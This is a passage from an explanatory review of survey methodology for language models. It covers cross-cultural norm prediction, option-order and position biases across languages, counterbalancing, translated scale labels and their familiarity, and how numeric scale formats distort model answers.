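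The human data came from 25,422 people in 90 societies, most of them students, who rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in ten situations, such as arguing at a party. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted each society's average ratings. With English prompts, the models' predictions varied between societies only 43 to 49 per cent as much as people's ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33.

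Midpoint responding alone does not explain this compression of differences between societies, because within a society the models spread their ratings of the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation 1.33 to 1.58 times as widely as people did. For example, the models rated arguing very differently from talking, even though their ratings for Brazil and Germany were similar.

The researchers then prompted the models in the local languages of 16 societies. This removed part of the compression described earlier, but the extra variation was often inaccurate. The variation in Claude's predictions rose from 41 to 82 per cent of the human variation, but the predictions' correlation with people's ratings rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Across the four models, the correlation rose by between 0.04 and 0.12.

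To find out where the extra variation came from, Eriksson and colleagues asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When the questions about all four countries are in Turkish, any effect of Turkish on the scale applies equally to each country. The table gives the variation between the countries as a share of the variation among people, counting only differences that recurred when the researchers repeated the prompts.

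| Model | All four in English | All four in one of the other languages (average) | Each in its own language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

GPT-5.4's predictions became more varied only when each country had its own language. This could be because scale use or translation differs between the languages, or because German brings out knowledge specifically about Germany. In Claude, more than half of the increase remained when all four countries shared a language, so differences in scale use between those languages cannot explain that part. But Claude may use a wider range of the scale in all four languages than in English, which would also magnify the differences between countries. GPT-5 showed no increase.

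The researchers also checked whether switching from English to each country's own language made the predictions reproduce more of the actual differences between the four countries. They calculated a slope that would be 1 if a model reproduced the differences in full and 0 if its predictions were unrelated to them. The switch raised the slope by 0.16 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Gemini, left it unchanged for Claude and lowered it by 0.07 for GPT-5. None of these changes was larger than its standard error, so the data do not show that local languages made the models more accurate about these countries.

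Algeria and Saudi Arabia are simpler to compare because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries. The slopes were between −0.02 and 0.10 with English prompts and between −0.19 and 0.06 with Arabic ones. Random error in the survey averages would pull the slopes towards zero, and the Saudi survey left out kissing, one of the behaviours the models predict best. Even so, if Arabic drew out more of the models' information about Arab societies, the Arabic prompts should have produced the higher slopes.

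## Whether option order works differently across languages

Labat and colleagues used every possible order of the options, but most value surveys of language models use only one. If order effects change with the prompt language, the results of those surveys are less comparable between languages. To find out whether they change, researchers must first separate a preference for a position from two other preferences that look the same.

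### Position, symbol and end of the scale

Suppose a model answers "strongly agree" when the options run from "A. Strongly agree" to "E. Strongly disagree". This may be its opinion, but the model may also favour the top position, the letter "A" or the agreeing end of the scale. The table shows how each kind of model would answer if the prompt changed.

| Change to the prompt | Favours the top position | Favours "A" | Favours the agreeing end | Holds the opinion |
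|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Strongly agree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Reverse the lines, letters included | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Reverse only the letters | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Reverse the options but keep "A" at the top | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
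| Replace the statement with its opposite | Strongly agree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

Researchers can isolate a model's preference for a position by reversing whole lines, so that each letter moves with its option, and its preference for a symbol by reversing only the letters. Many studies reverse the options but keep "A" at the top, so they cannot distinguish the two preferences. Numbered scales have the same problem if the numbers stay in place. Researchers also need a reverse-keyed statement to separate a preference for the agreeing end of the scale from a real opinion.

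Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, measured position preference by repeatedly sending models meaningless prompts and counting which positions they chose. Opinions can't explain a preference measured this way, but a model may rely more on position when it has no content to judge.

### Answers that became random after adjustment

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey on subjects such as sex, health insurance and employment, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each option letter. All the models had a substantial bias towards or against "A", and the smaller ones often chose the same letter almost regardless of the question.

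In a further test on five families of older models, the researchers shuffled letters and positions separately. Both affected answers to most questions, but letters generally had the larger effect. When the researchers replaced "B" with "I", small models favoured "I" over "A". Models may favour these letters because both are also common English words. With less distinctive letters, such as "R", "S" and "N", the preference for particular letters weakened and the preference for particular positions grew. If the preference for "A" comes from English text, it may be weaker in languages where "a" is not a word.

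Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. The base models' adjusted answers were close to uniformly random on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but even GPT-4, the closest to the American population, was nearer to the census than to random choice on only six of the 25 questions. The researchers found the same pattern with opinion questions, including some from the World Values Survey, and not only with questions about one's own sex or health insurance, which a model may reasonably answer at random.

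A uniform result after adjustment for option order may reflect a model's reliance on position rather than balanced opinions. If a model always chooses "A", averaging its answers over all orders of five options gives each opinion exactly 20 per cent, so the model will resemble whichever population is most evenly divided. If a model relies on position more in Hindi than in English, its adjusted Hindi answers will look like those of a more divided society. These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the better models in Labat and colleagues' study gave fairly consistent answers across orders.

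### A preference for the last option

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, tested nine instruction-tuned models on 62 World Values Survey questions in English. They created 11 variants of each question, with changes that included reversing the options, adding or removing a middle option, removing "don't know", introducing typing errors and paraphrasing the question. Each model answered the original and every variant 25 times, for a total of 167,400 answers.

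All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The table also gives the share of questions on which reversing the options left the distribution of a model's answers exactly the same.

| Model | Increase in choices when the first option moved to the end | Questions with identical answers after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,027% | 8% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 189% | 47% |
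| Llama 3.3 70B | 118% | 50% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 100% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82% | 32% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 15% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 0% |

The percentages depend heavily on how often a model chose the option before the order was reversed. An increase of 2,027 per cent multiplies the count by about 21, so with 1,550 answers in each condition, the 8-billion-parameter Llama can have chosen the first option at most 72 times before the reversal. A small increase does not show that a model is reliable. The smallest Llama had the weakest preference for the last option, yet its distribution of answers changed on every question, probably because its answers were close to random.

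Rupprecht and colleagues compare this preference for later options to the recency effect in spoken surveys, where people tend to choose the options they heard last. In written surveys, people more often favour the first options. The models therefore resemble people answering spoken surveys, even though they received written questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that order effects in humans are usually modest. In that study, reversing the answer scale shifted a small Microsoft model's average answer by about 0.20 on a normalised scale, again towards later options.

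Adding a middle option moved the answers of three of the better models towards the centre, as it does with people, but typing errors in the questions also changed the models' answers. When Rupprecht and colleagues reversed the options, they kept the numbers in place, so "very important" went from 1 to 5 on a five-point scale. An apparent preference for the last position could therefore be a preference for high numbers.

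Whether a model favours the first or last option also depends on how it has to answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5 mini favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view freely. It favoured the last-listed option by 12.9 points in a forced choice and by 23.3 points in yes/no answers.

### Position effects in several languages

Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025), in *Position of Uncertainty*, compared position effects in English, Russian, German, Hindi and Vietnamese. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions with factual answers. Each prompt contained several passages, only one of which was relevant to the question. The researchers placed this passage at the top, in the middle or at the bottom and measured how often the model answered correctly.

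The figures below are the accuracy with the passage at the bottom minus the accuracy with it at the top, in percentage points. They come from prompts that gave no hints about which passage was relevant.

| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | +0.4 | −2.1 |
| Russian | +0.5 | −4.0 |
| German | +0.5 | −7.3 |
| Hindi | +2.4 | −8.5 |
| Vietnamese | −1.3 | −8.1 |

Llama did better with the passage at the top in every language. Qwen did slightly better with it at the bottom in four of the five languages, though most of its differences are so small that they could be chance. Menschikov and colleagues conclude that the effect depends mainly on the model and varies somewhat between languages.

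Even that variation may come from differences between datasets rather than languages. The German, Hindi and Vietnamese questions came from one dataset, and option order affects Llama nearly equally in all three languages. The English and Russian questions came from two other datasets, on which both models were much more accurate.

This task is quite different from a value survey because the passages are much longer than answer options and the model has to find a fact instead of choosing an opinion. The results make it plausible that a model carries the same position preference from one language to another, but they cannot show which survey option it will favour.

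Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that most models did best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or the end. In multiple-choice questions, the models generally did best when the correct answer was the first option.

The multiple-choice part of their study is closer to a survey. It used knowledge questions in English, Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, with "A" always at the top. The researchers moved the correct answer through all four positions and measured the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy. These are the results for five of the eight models, in percentage points:

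| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

English had the smallest gap in six of the eight models. However, the English test used about ten times as many questions, and in the other languages chance alone can produce a gap of up to about two points. The larger gaps are well above that. The largest gap was in Japanese for three models, Chinese for two, Spanish for two and Arabic for one. The level of position bias in a language therefore depends on the model.

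Li and colleagues obtained these figures by prompting the models to think step by step. In English, most models had larger gaps when they answered directly. DeepSeek-V4's gap, for example, was 8.1 points instead of 1.5. Value surveys often ask for just a letter or number, so their order effects may be larger than the table suggests. Knowing the answer to a factual question also limits the influence of position, and a model may have no comparable answer to a question about family duty.

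### Moral judgments in six languages

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) reports the closest multilingual test on questions of value. Eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged what people did in up to 105 short stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. In one condition, the model chose between two complete statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did", each labelled with a letter. Every pair appeared in both orders.

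On average, the models favoured the second statement by 0.05, so a model with otherwise no preference between the statements would choose the second one 55 per cent of the time. Averaged over the six languages, this bias ranged from 0.01 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 0.12 for Mistral Medium 3.5. It changed little when the researchers phrased the question negatively, as in "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"

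The models also favoured the word "no" in every language, by an average of 0.11. The strength of this preference depended on the combination of model and language much more than the preference for the second statement did. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* also reported a preference for "no", but Huang and colleagues tested this better by asking about each story with opposite terms, such as "wrong" and "right". Part of the effect could still be real opinion, since a model may reasonably answer "no" to both if it treats an act as morally neutral.

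A choice between two statements cannot show how a model uses a graded scale, because it has no middle option and only a first and last position. No study appears to have separately measured preferences for position, symbol and scale end on a graded opinion scale in several languages.

### What counterbalancing removes

Counterbalancing means presenting the options in several orders so that no option benefits from its position. The simplest form uses the original order and its reverse. Suppose a model's opinion corresponds to "agree", or 4 on a five-point scale. If a bias towards options at the top of the list shifts its average answer by half a point, the average is 4.5 when "strongly agree" comes first and 3.5 when "strongly disagree" does. The mean of the two is 4, so the bias cancels out.

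It does not cancel completely if the model sometimes ignores the question. Suppose the model takes the first option in 30 per cent of its answers, whatever it is, and otherwise answers "agree":

original order: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3

reversed order: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1

Counterbalancing has stopped the position preference from favouring either side, but the mean is 3.7 instead of 4, which is too close to the middle. A model with the same opinion but no position preference in another language would score 4, creating a false difference of 0.3 points. The model also chooses an end point in 30 per cent of its answers in both orders, which would count as extreme responding. If the assumption about the model is right, researchers can correct the average using this 30 per cent, which they can find by dividing the difference between the two orders (1.2) by the distance between the end points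 (4).

Reversal has another weakness: the neutral option is third in both orders. It therefore cannot distinguish midpoint responding from a preference for the middle of the list. Using all 120 orders can, because each option is then third in 24 of them. Here two models answer "agree" 60 per cent of the time, and the table gives their share of neutral answers:

| The other 40 per cent of answers | Original order | Reversed order | All 120 orders |
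|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever option is third | 40% | 40% | 8% |
| The neutral option, wherever it is | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Shuffling the options can produce an order such as "agree, strongly disagree, neutral, strongly agree, disagree", which no longer runs from one extreme to the other, and the model may answer differently for that reason. If "A" always stays at the top, the effects of position and letter also can't be separated. Combining every order of the five options with every order of the five letters would take 14,400 prompts per question.

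Cyclic rotation is a compromise in which the researcher moves the last option to the top and repeats this until every option has been in every position. With five options, this takes five prompts instead of the 120 needed to test every order, and it keeps most neighbouring options together. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes rotation as the main established remedy. It also cites a comparison in which changing the order gave slightly more reliable results than repeating the same prompt, at equal cost. Repetition reduces random variation but doesn't remove a constant preference for one position.

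*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a test that rotated the order of three answer options, one of which was "unknown". The model chose "unknown" 92.6 per cent of the time when it came first and about 95 per cent of the time when it came second or third. Although these averages are close, on 7.8 per cent of the questions the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when only the order changed. Such switches could easily affect the results of a survey with few questions.

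When a questionnaire has many questions, researchers can spread the different option orders across them. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas in English, each with ten possible answers, one for each of ten groups of societies, such as Nordic Europe or Confucian Asia. Ten options can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the researchers used a Latin square, a set of ten orders in which every option appears once in every position.

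The models still chose answers more often when they were listed first. If position made no difference, the Eastern European answer would have been in first place 10 per cent of the times the models chose it. It was in first place 15.5 per cent of those times and in eighth place 6.4 per cent. The models therefore chose it more than twice as often in first place as in eighth, although Rahman and Salam call the position effects negligible because Cramér's V was between 0.05 and 0.09. The effect was weakest for the Nordic answer, which the models chose most often overall. Position seems to matter more when an option's content makes the models less likely to choose it.

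Across the whole set, the Latin square prevented this preference from favouring one region. But each model saw each dilemma only once, so its answer to a single dilemma still depended on the option order. Researchers comparing 24 survey questions across languages want to interpret individual items, so they would instead need to rotate the options within each question and use the same orders in every language.

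### Order effects and the three views

There is little evidence that models pick up the response habits of each language's speakers. Cross-cultural psychologists have mainly compared how often people agree or choose the ends or middle of a scale, so there is no established ranking of languages by human order effects to compare models against. If the effects came from each language's text, different models should at least be most affected in the same languages, but Li and colleagues found that the most affected languages differed between models.

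The results fit better with the view that response habits come from the model and the questionnaire. Llama preferred early passages in all five languages, and the direction of GPT-5 mini's bias changed with the answer format. Language can still affect the size of the bias, as GPT-5.2's large gap in Chinese shows. A single fixed order could therefore create a false difference between languages even if the bias comes from the model.

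Order effects cannot explain every difference between languages, so languages may still draw out different values. Labat and colleagues still found differences between languages after using all 120 orders. Huang and colleagues balanced both the order of the statements and the wording of the questions, and scored each judgment from 0 to 1. The same model's judgments of a story differed by an average of 0.10 between two languages, while different models' judgments in the same language differed by 0.15. Translation and chance may account for part of the 0.10. Within a single language, having a model answer in a free sentence instead of choosing a letter also typically changed its judgments by 0.10.

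## Whether the scale means the same in every language

Researchers can balance the order of the options in every language, but they have to translate the labels. In French, "strongly agree" can be translated literally as "fortement d'accord" or more idiomatically as "tout à fait d'accord". If one phrase attracts more answers than the other, the translator's choice changes the French results, and the difference can look like a French response style. Most of the direct evidence on labels comes from studies of people. The evidence on models mainly concerns numbering, the number of points and missing endpoint labels, all in English.

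### Strong labels and familiar labels

Survey researchers have usually attributed the effect of a label to its strength. According to this intensity hypothesis, fewer people choose "completely agree" than "strongly agree" because complete agreement is a more extreme position. *The Effect of Familiarity with the Response Category Labels on Item Response* (Weijters, Geuens and Baumgartner, 2013) proposed a familiarity hypothesis, that people choose an end point more often when its label is a common phrase. People process common word combinations faster, and psychologists have found that people more readily believe and prefer what they process easily.

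The two hypotheses make opposite predictions when one label is both stronger and more familiar than another. The researchers found such a pair in Dutch. People rated "volledig eens" (completely agree) 9.6 out of 10 for strength and 8.6 for familiarity, and they rated "sterk eens" (strongly agree) 7.9 and 3.6. A Google search limited to Dutch pages in Belgium gave 110,000 hits for the first phrase and 510 for the second.

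Weijters and colleagues then randomly assigned 218 Dutch speakers to a scale with end points labelled "completely" or "strongly" and gave them 16 statements on unrelated subjects. As the familiarity hypothesis predicts, people chose more end points with "completely", the stronger label (an average of 4.4, against 3.1 with "strongly").

The label also changed how strongly answers were related to age, so a label can apparently distort relationships between variables as well as averages. Agreement with a statement about avoiding food high in cholesterol rose by 0.034 points per year of age when the label used "completely" and by 0.015 when it used "strongly". The researchers picked this statement because it had the strongest correlation with age, so the effect on other statements may be smaller.

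A second experiment covered 982 English or French speakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and France. Each person saw one of six endpoint labels. These are the results for Britain and France, with the least familiar label in each country set to 0:

| English label | Familiarity | End points chosen, out of 16 | French label | Familiarity | End points chosen, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
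| strongly | 0.85 | 2.22 | fortement | 0.15 | 2.03 |
| completely | 1.24 | 2.96 | complètement | 1.07 | 3.28 |
| extremely | 0 | 3.07 | extrêmement | 0 | 2.55 |
| definitely | 0.95 | 2.66 | définitivement | 0.25 | 2.95 |
| fully | 1.00 | 2.73 | entièrement | 1.25 | 3.15 |
| very much | 0.32 | 2.69 | tout à fait | 1.47 | 3.39 |

Across all labels and groups, a label's familiarity predicted the number of end-point responses, but its strength did not. Familiarity explained only 14 per cent of the variation, however, and the pattern differs between groups. Calculated for each group from the published averages, the correlation between familiarity and end-point responses is 0.83 in France, 0.60 in the United States and 0.39 among French-speaking Canadians. It is −0.15 among English-speaking Canadians and −0.28 in Britain, where the least familiar label received the most end-point responses. Only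 about 33 people in each group saw each label, so these correlations are imprecise.

### Matching labels by search counts

For researchers who cannot run such an experiment in every language, Weijters and colleagues suggest estimating familiarity from a search engine:

familiarity = ln(hits for "strongly agree" ÷ hits for "agree")

The division is necessary because widely used languages have more web pages, so even a rare French phrase can get more hits than a common Dutch one. The researcher scores several candidate labels in each language and picks a pair with similar scores.

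For Britain and France, search counts matched "strongly" with "fortement". People used the end points about equally often with those two labels, and much more often with "tout à fait". However, people rated "strongly" at 0.85 and "fortement" at only 0.15. Ratings and search counts correlated at 0.88 or more within each group, but the two measures can evidently produce different matches across languages.

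The researchers also applied the formula to a consumer survey of 13,520 people in 17 European groups, each defined by a country and a language. Familiarity with the labels explained 46 per cent of the variation between groups in how often people chose an end point instead of the option next to it. The French labels were among the most familiar and the Slovak ones the least. For every 100 times they chose an option next to an end point, respondents in France chose an end point 87 times and those in Slovakia 30 times.

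These labels were not randomly assigned, and they do not explain every difference between countries. Britain, Poland and Romania had almost the same familiarity score, yet their figures were 44, 68 and 75. Real differences in response style could account for that. Some national differences in extreme responding that psychologists have attributed to culture may instead come from the labels. If so, a model that failed to reproduce them would be missing an effect of translation.

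### Translations in long-running surveys

Translating a large survey often changes its answer scale. Villar (2009), in *Agreement answer scale design for multilingual surveys*, compared questionnaires from the International Social Survey Programme. The English scale has plain "agree" and "disagree" as its second and fourth options, but several countries weakened these to something like "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree". In the 2004 Swiss questionnaires, the second option was plain agreement in German and Italian but "plutôt d'accord" (rather in agreement) in French.

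In data from more than 40 countries, extreme responding was higher where the translation used a modifier such as "somewhat" in "somewhat agree", but acquiescence was not. This is probably because people who simply agree find "somewhat agree" too weak and choose "strongly agree" instead. In the 1999 survey, differences between countries made up 24 per cent of the variation in extreme responding, and controlling for the modifier reduced this between-country variation by about a third. But countries chose their own translations, so other differences between them may have contributed.

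Villar also compared five countries' answers to eight statements about women's employment. The options with a modifier were less useful for telling apart people with different attitudes.

A German experiment found much smaller effects. The European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme translate essentially the same English scale into German differently. The first runs from "stimme stark zu" (strongly agree) to "lehne stark ab" (strongly reject). The second runs from "stimme voll und ganz zu" (completely agree) to "stimme überhaupt nicht zu" (do not agree at all). The labels therefore differ in strength. They also differ in polarity, because the first scale ends in the opposite of agreement (bipolar) and the second ends in its absence (unipolar).

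Schick, Behr and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a Single Best Way how to Word a Typical English*, randomly assigned 1,010 people in Germany to answer the same 15 items on one of four scales used there, two of them from long-running surveys. Average answers differed significantly between scales on five items, but never between the two long-running surveys' scales. Extreme and midpoint responding did not differ between any of the four.

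This result conflicts with Villar's, since two of the four scales had modifiers on the second and fourth options. It is also hard to reconcile with the Dutch experiment. Schick and colleagues had about 250 people per scale, more than twice as many as Weijters and colleagues, so they should have detected an effect as large as the Dutch one. However, they did not measure familiarity, and the German labels may differ less in how familiar they are. Their participants belonged to an online survey panel and may have been used to such scales. Nearly all the differences they found came from people with less education.

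The literal Slovenian translation of "strongly agree" sounds unnatural. In *Translation Symmetry and Familiarity of End-Point Anchor Points in Likert Scales*, Šulc, Erčulj and Mihelič (2025) gave 532 smartphone users 26 statements about information security. One group saw a scale with the literal "močno" (strongly) at both ends, while the other saw one that ran from "sploh se ne strinjam" (do not agree at all) to "se popolnoma strinjam" (I completely agree), which sound more natural.

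The researchers report that people chose "completely agree" an average of 66.2 times per statement and "strongly agree" 51.7 times, a significant difference. But the "completely" group was larger, with 276 members compared with 256, and the shares choosing each label were 24 and 20 per cent. Repeating the researchers' test on these shares lowers the test statistic from 2.0 to about 1.4, which is not significant, although a test that compared the two groups statement by statement might be more sensitive. The groups' average attitudes did not differ significantly either. The experiment therefore adds only weak support for the familiarity hypothesis.

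These studies show that labels can change how people use a scale, but they don't show that every difference in wording does. The Dutch experiment is the clearest case, and its two labels differed in familiarity about as much as any the researchers tested.

### How a label can look like a value

A balanced questionnaire does not protect against label effects. Suppose a model answers 4 to every forward-keyed statement and 2 to every reverse-keyed one. By the formulas given earlier for separating attitude from bias, its attitude is 4 and its bias is 0. Now suppose that a translation makes one or both endpoint labels so attractive that the model moves from the neighbouring option to the end point:

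| More attractive label | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Attitude | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Both end points | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Only "strongly agree" | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Only "strongly disagree" | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

If a translation makes both labels more attractive, the whole effect looks like a stronger opinion, but if it makes only one more attractive, half the effect looks like a stronger opinion and half like directional bias. A natural but asymmetrical translation, such as the Slovenian one, could therefore produce what looks like acquiescence or its opposite.

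### Familiar labels and language models

Label familiarity may affect language models at least as much as it affects people. The proposed explanation in people is that a common phrase is easier to process and therefore feels more acceptable. The effect could be more direct in a language model, because common phrases are already more probable in its output. A model that has to write out its answer in French might favour "tout à fait d'accord" over "fortement d'accord" simply because the first phrase is more common.

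This remains a hypothesis, and the effect may be small. When researchers ask for a number or letter, as many do, the model never has to produce the label, so familiarity could matter only through how the model reads the options. Later training may also outweigh the effect of word frequency. The models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested in Lithuanian hardly ever chose end points, so an unfamiliar label could not make those choices much rarer.

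The Dutch experiment would be easy to repeat with a model. A researcher could give it the same unrelated statements with "volledig eens" and "sterk eens" as endpoint labels, and ask for written labels in one condition and letters in another. If word frequency is the cause, the difference between the labels should be larger when the model writes them out. If the model's output probabilities are available, the researcher could also replace the search counts with the probability the model assigns to each phrase in ordinary sentences.

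### Countries in reverse order

When a scale has no labels at all, a model has to infer which end is which. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* reports what can happen when a model gets this wrong. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, received descriptions of 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey and answered 42 survey questions in the role of each respondent. For 39 questions, the prompt gave the scale only as a range of numbers, such as "Scale: 0-10".

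For each question, the researcher correlated the model's 30 country averages with the survey's. A correlation of 1 would mean the model's averages rise exactly in step with the survey's, and a negative correlation would mean the model tends to rank the countries in reverse order. With Qwen, the correlation was 0.82 for trust in the police and close to 0.80 for trust in parliament and the legal system. It was −0.82 for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, and −0.73 for whether same-sex couples should have the right to adopt.

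Eleven of the 42 correlations were negative. Ten of those came from the 13 reverse-coded questions, where a higher number means less of what the question measures. On the statement about gay men and lesbians, for example, 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement, so accepting countries have low averages. Qwen seems to have taken a high number to mean acceptance. Reverse coding differs from reverse keying because it concerns only the numbers. This statement is reverse-coded even though it is forward-keyed for acceptance.

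If Qwen's picture of each country was accurate but it misread the scale, naming the country should make its ranking worse on reverse-coded questions and better on the others. Putting the end points into words should remove the problem. The researcher tested this on 22 of the questions, with and without the country named and with and without worded end points. The table shows the number of questions on which naming the country raised the correlation. The first row covers the full set of 42 questions. The second covers the smaller experiment, excluding two questions on which the model's answers hardly varied.

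| Scale in the prompt | Other questions | Reverse-coded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 27 of 29 | 1 of 13 |
| End points also in words | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

When the prompt named the country, the median correlation across the 22 questions was 0.32 with numbers only and 0.65 with endpoint labels. With labels but no country cue, it was 0.39, so the model needed both to rank the countries well. Llama showed the same interaction between the country cue and the labels. Within a country, the labels only slightly improved predictions of who would give higher answers, raising the median correlation from 0.01 to 0.08.

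All the prompts were in English, and larger models may infer the direction of a scale more reliably. The experiment also tested predictions about countries rather than the models' own values. But the same error could affect a comparison of languages. On some World Values Survey questions, 1 means "very important", and a model that reads the numbers correctly in one language and backwards in another would appear to hold opposite values. A missing or badly translated endpoint label could cause this.

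### Number of points and numbering

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, varied the numeric format of the rating scales they gave to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models rated news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, were signed (such as −2 to +2) or unsigned (such as 1 to 5), and allowed either whole numbers only or decimals as well.

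To compare the scales, the researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 1:

converted score = (score − lowest point) ÷ (highest point − lowest point)

Changing one feature of the scale moved the converted score by about 0.10 on average. It also moved about a fifth of the texts into a different category when the researchers divided the range into low, middle and high. Detailed scoring instructions made almost no difference to these shifts.

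Rounding explains part of the shift between decimal and whole-number answers. On a three-point scale, whole-number answers convert only to 0, 0.5 or 1. If a model's judgments were spread evenly, rounding would move each by 0.125 on average, and the observed shift was 0.146. On a 21-point scale, rounding would account for only about 0.013 of the observed 0.078. Random variation between runs may explain some of the rest.

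Toxicity ratings were the most sensitive, with 29 to 40 per cent of comments changing category, compared with 8 to 10 per cent of film reviews. Toxicity runs from absent to severe and has no natural opposite. On signed scales, the models seem to have used 0 for "not toxic", although 0 is the middle of the scale. A comment rated +1 on a scale from −2 to +2 then counts as three-quarters of the way up. Importance ratings, which are common in value surveys, also run from none to a lot, so signed numbers might distort them in the same way.

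People's answers, too, depend on whether a scale includes negative numbers. In a 1991 experiment that Jo and colleagues describe, people chose the lower half of a success scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. With negative numbers, they took "not at all successful" to mean failure rather than just a lack of success. On other questions, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) found the opposite trend, with lower average answers on the scale with negative numbers. They suggest that the effect depends on the item, which would make it hard to correct with a single adjustment.

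Rating a text differs from answering a value survey because the model is given the evidence and doesn't have to express an opinion. On a survey, the scale may affect the model's answers more if its position is vague, or less if training has given it a firm one. All the texts were in English.

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, came closer to a value survey. They gave three small models 158 questions about gender from American opinion polls, as multiple choice, as free text and as agreement scales with 2 to 10 points. Of the three models, Mistral gave the answers closest to the public's in multiple choice and free text, but the furthest from them on agreement scales. The reverse was true of Gemma.

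The agreement scales also changed the task, because the researchers turned each original option into a separate statement. A model could then agree with several options it originally had to choose between. The researchers averaged the ratings, which by itself brings the results closer to the public's. This averaging may partly explain why the ranking of the models changed.

The number of points on the scale affected the results more than whether high numbers meant agreement or disagreement, and two-point scales gave the most distinctive results. The prompts in this test explained in words what the end points meant, which may explain why the finding seems to contradict the reversed country rankings.

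Merzlyakova and colleagues also used 360 reading questions designed to detect gender stereotypes. Half could not be answered from the passage, so the midpoint of an agreement scale would have been appropriate, but the models often took a side. The models answering in Lithuanian, by contrast, chose the middle more often than people did. A tendency to choose the midpoint in one questionnaire may therefore not carry over to another, even in the same language.

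### What a translated scale must keep constant

If the English scale is bipolar, running from disagreement to agreement, the translation should not be unipolar, running from no agreement to agreement. Schick and colleagues cite German studies in which people favoured the positive options more on fully labelled bipolar scales than on unipolar ones. A change of polarity between languages could therefore be mistaken for a difference in acquiescence.

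The midpoint "neither agree nor disagree" suggests indifference, while the German midpoint "teils, teils" (partly this, partly that) suggests mixed feelings. One scale in the German experiment used "teils, teils", and most of the significant differences involved that scale. It also differed from the others in other ways, so the midpoint may not be the cause.

The strength of a label matters for the inner options as well as the end points, as the added "somewhat" shows. Researchers can ask native speakers to rate the strength of each label, for example from 0 to 20, and choose translations with similar averages. Villar notes that this method is limited because people may treat the options as evenly spaced once they see them together as a scale, whatever the words mean on their own.

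The translated answer label that best matches the original in strength may not be the best match in familiarity, and matching both may not be enough to make answers comparable. By people's ratings, the closest French equivalent of the British "strongly agree" is "complètement d'accord", which is similar in strength and familiarity. Yet the French group using this label chose an average of 3.28 end points, compared with 2.22 for the British group using "strongly agree". Much of this gap could be due to chance, because the groups were small, or to a difference in response style.

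In every language, the scale should have the same number of points, the same signs and the same direction, and its end points should be labelled in words. Digits in other scripts can also cause problems when a program reads the answers.

No translation will match on all five. Jo and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with at least one alternative scale. In a multilingual survey, this could be a second acceptable translation of the labels in each language. If the results from two French versions differ as much as the French and English results do, the gap between the languages is not good evidence of different values.

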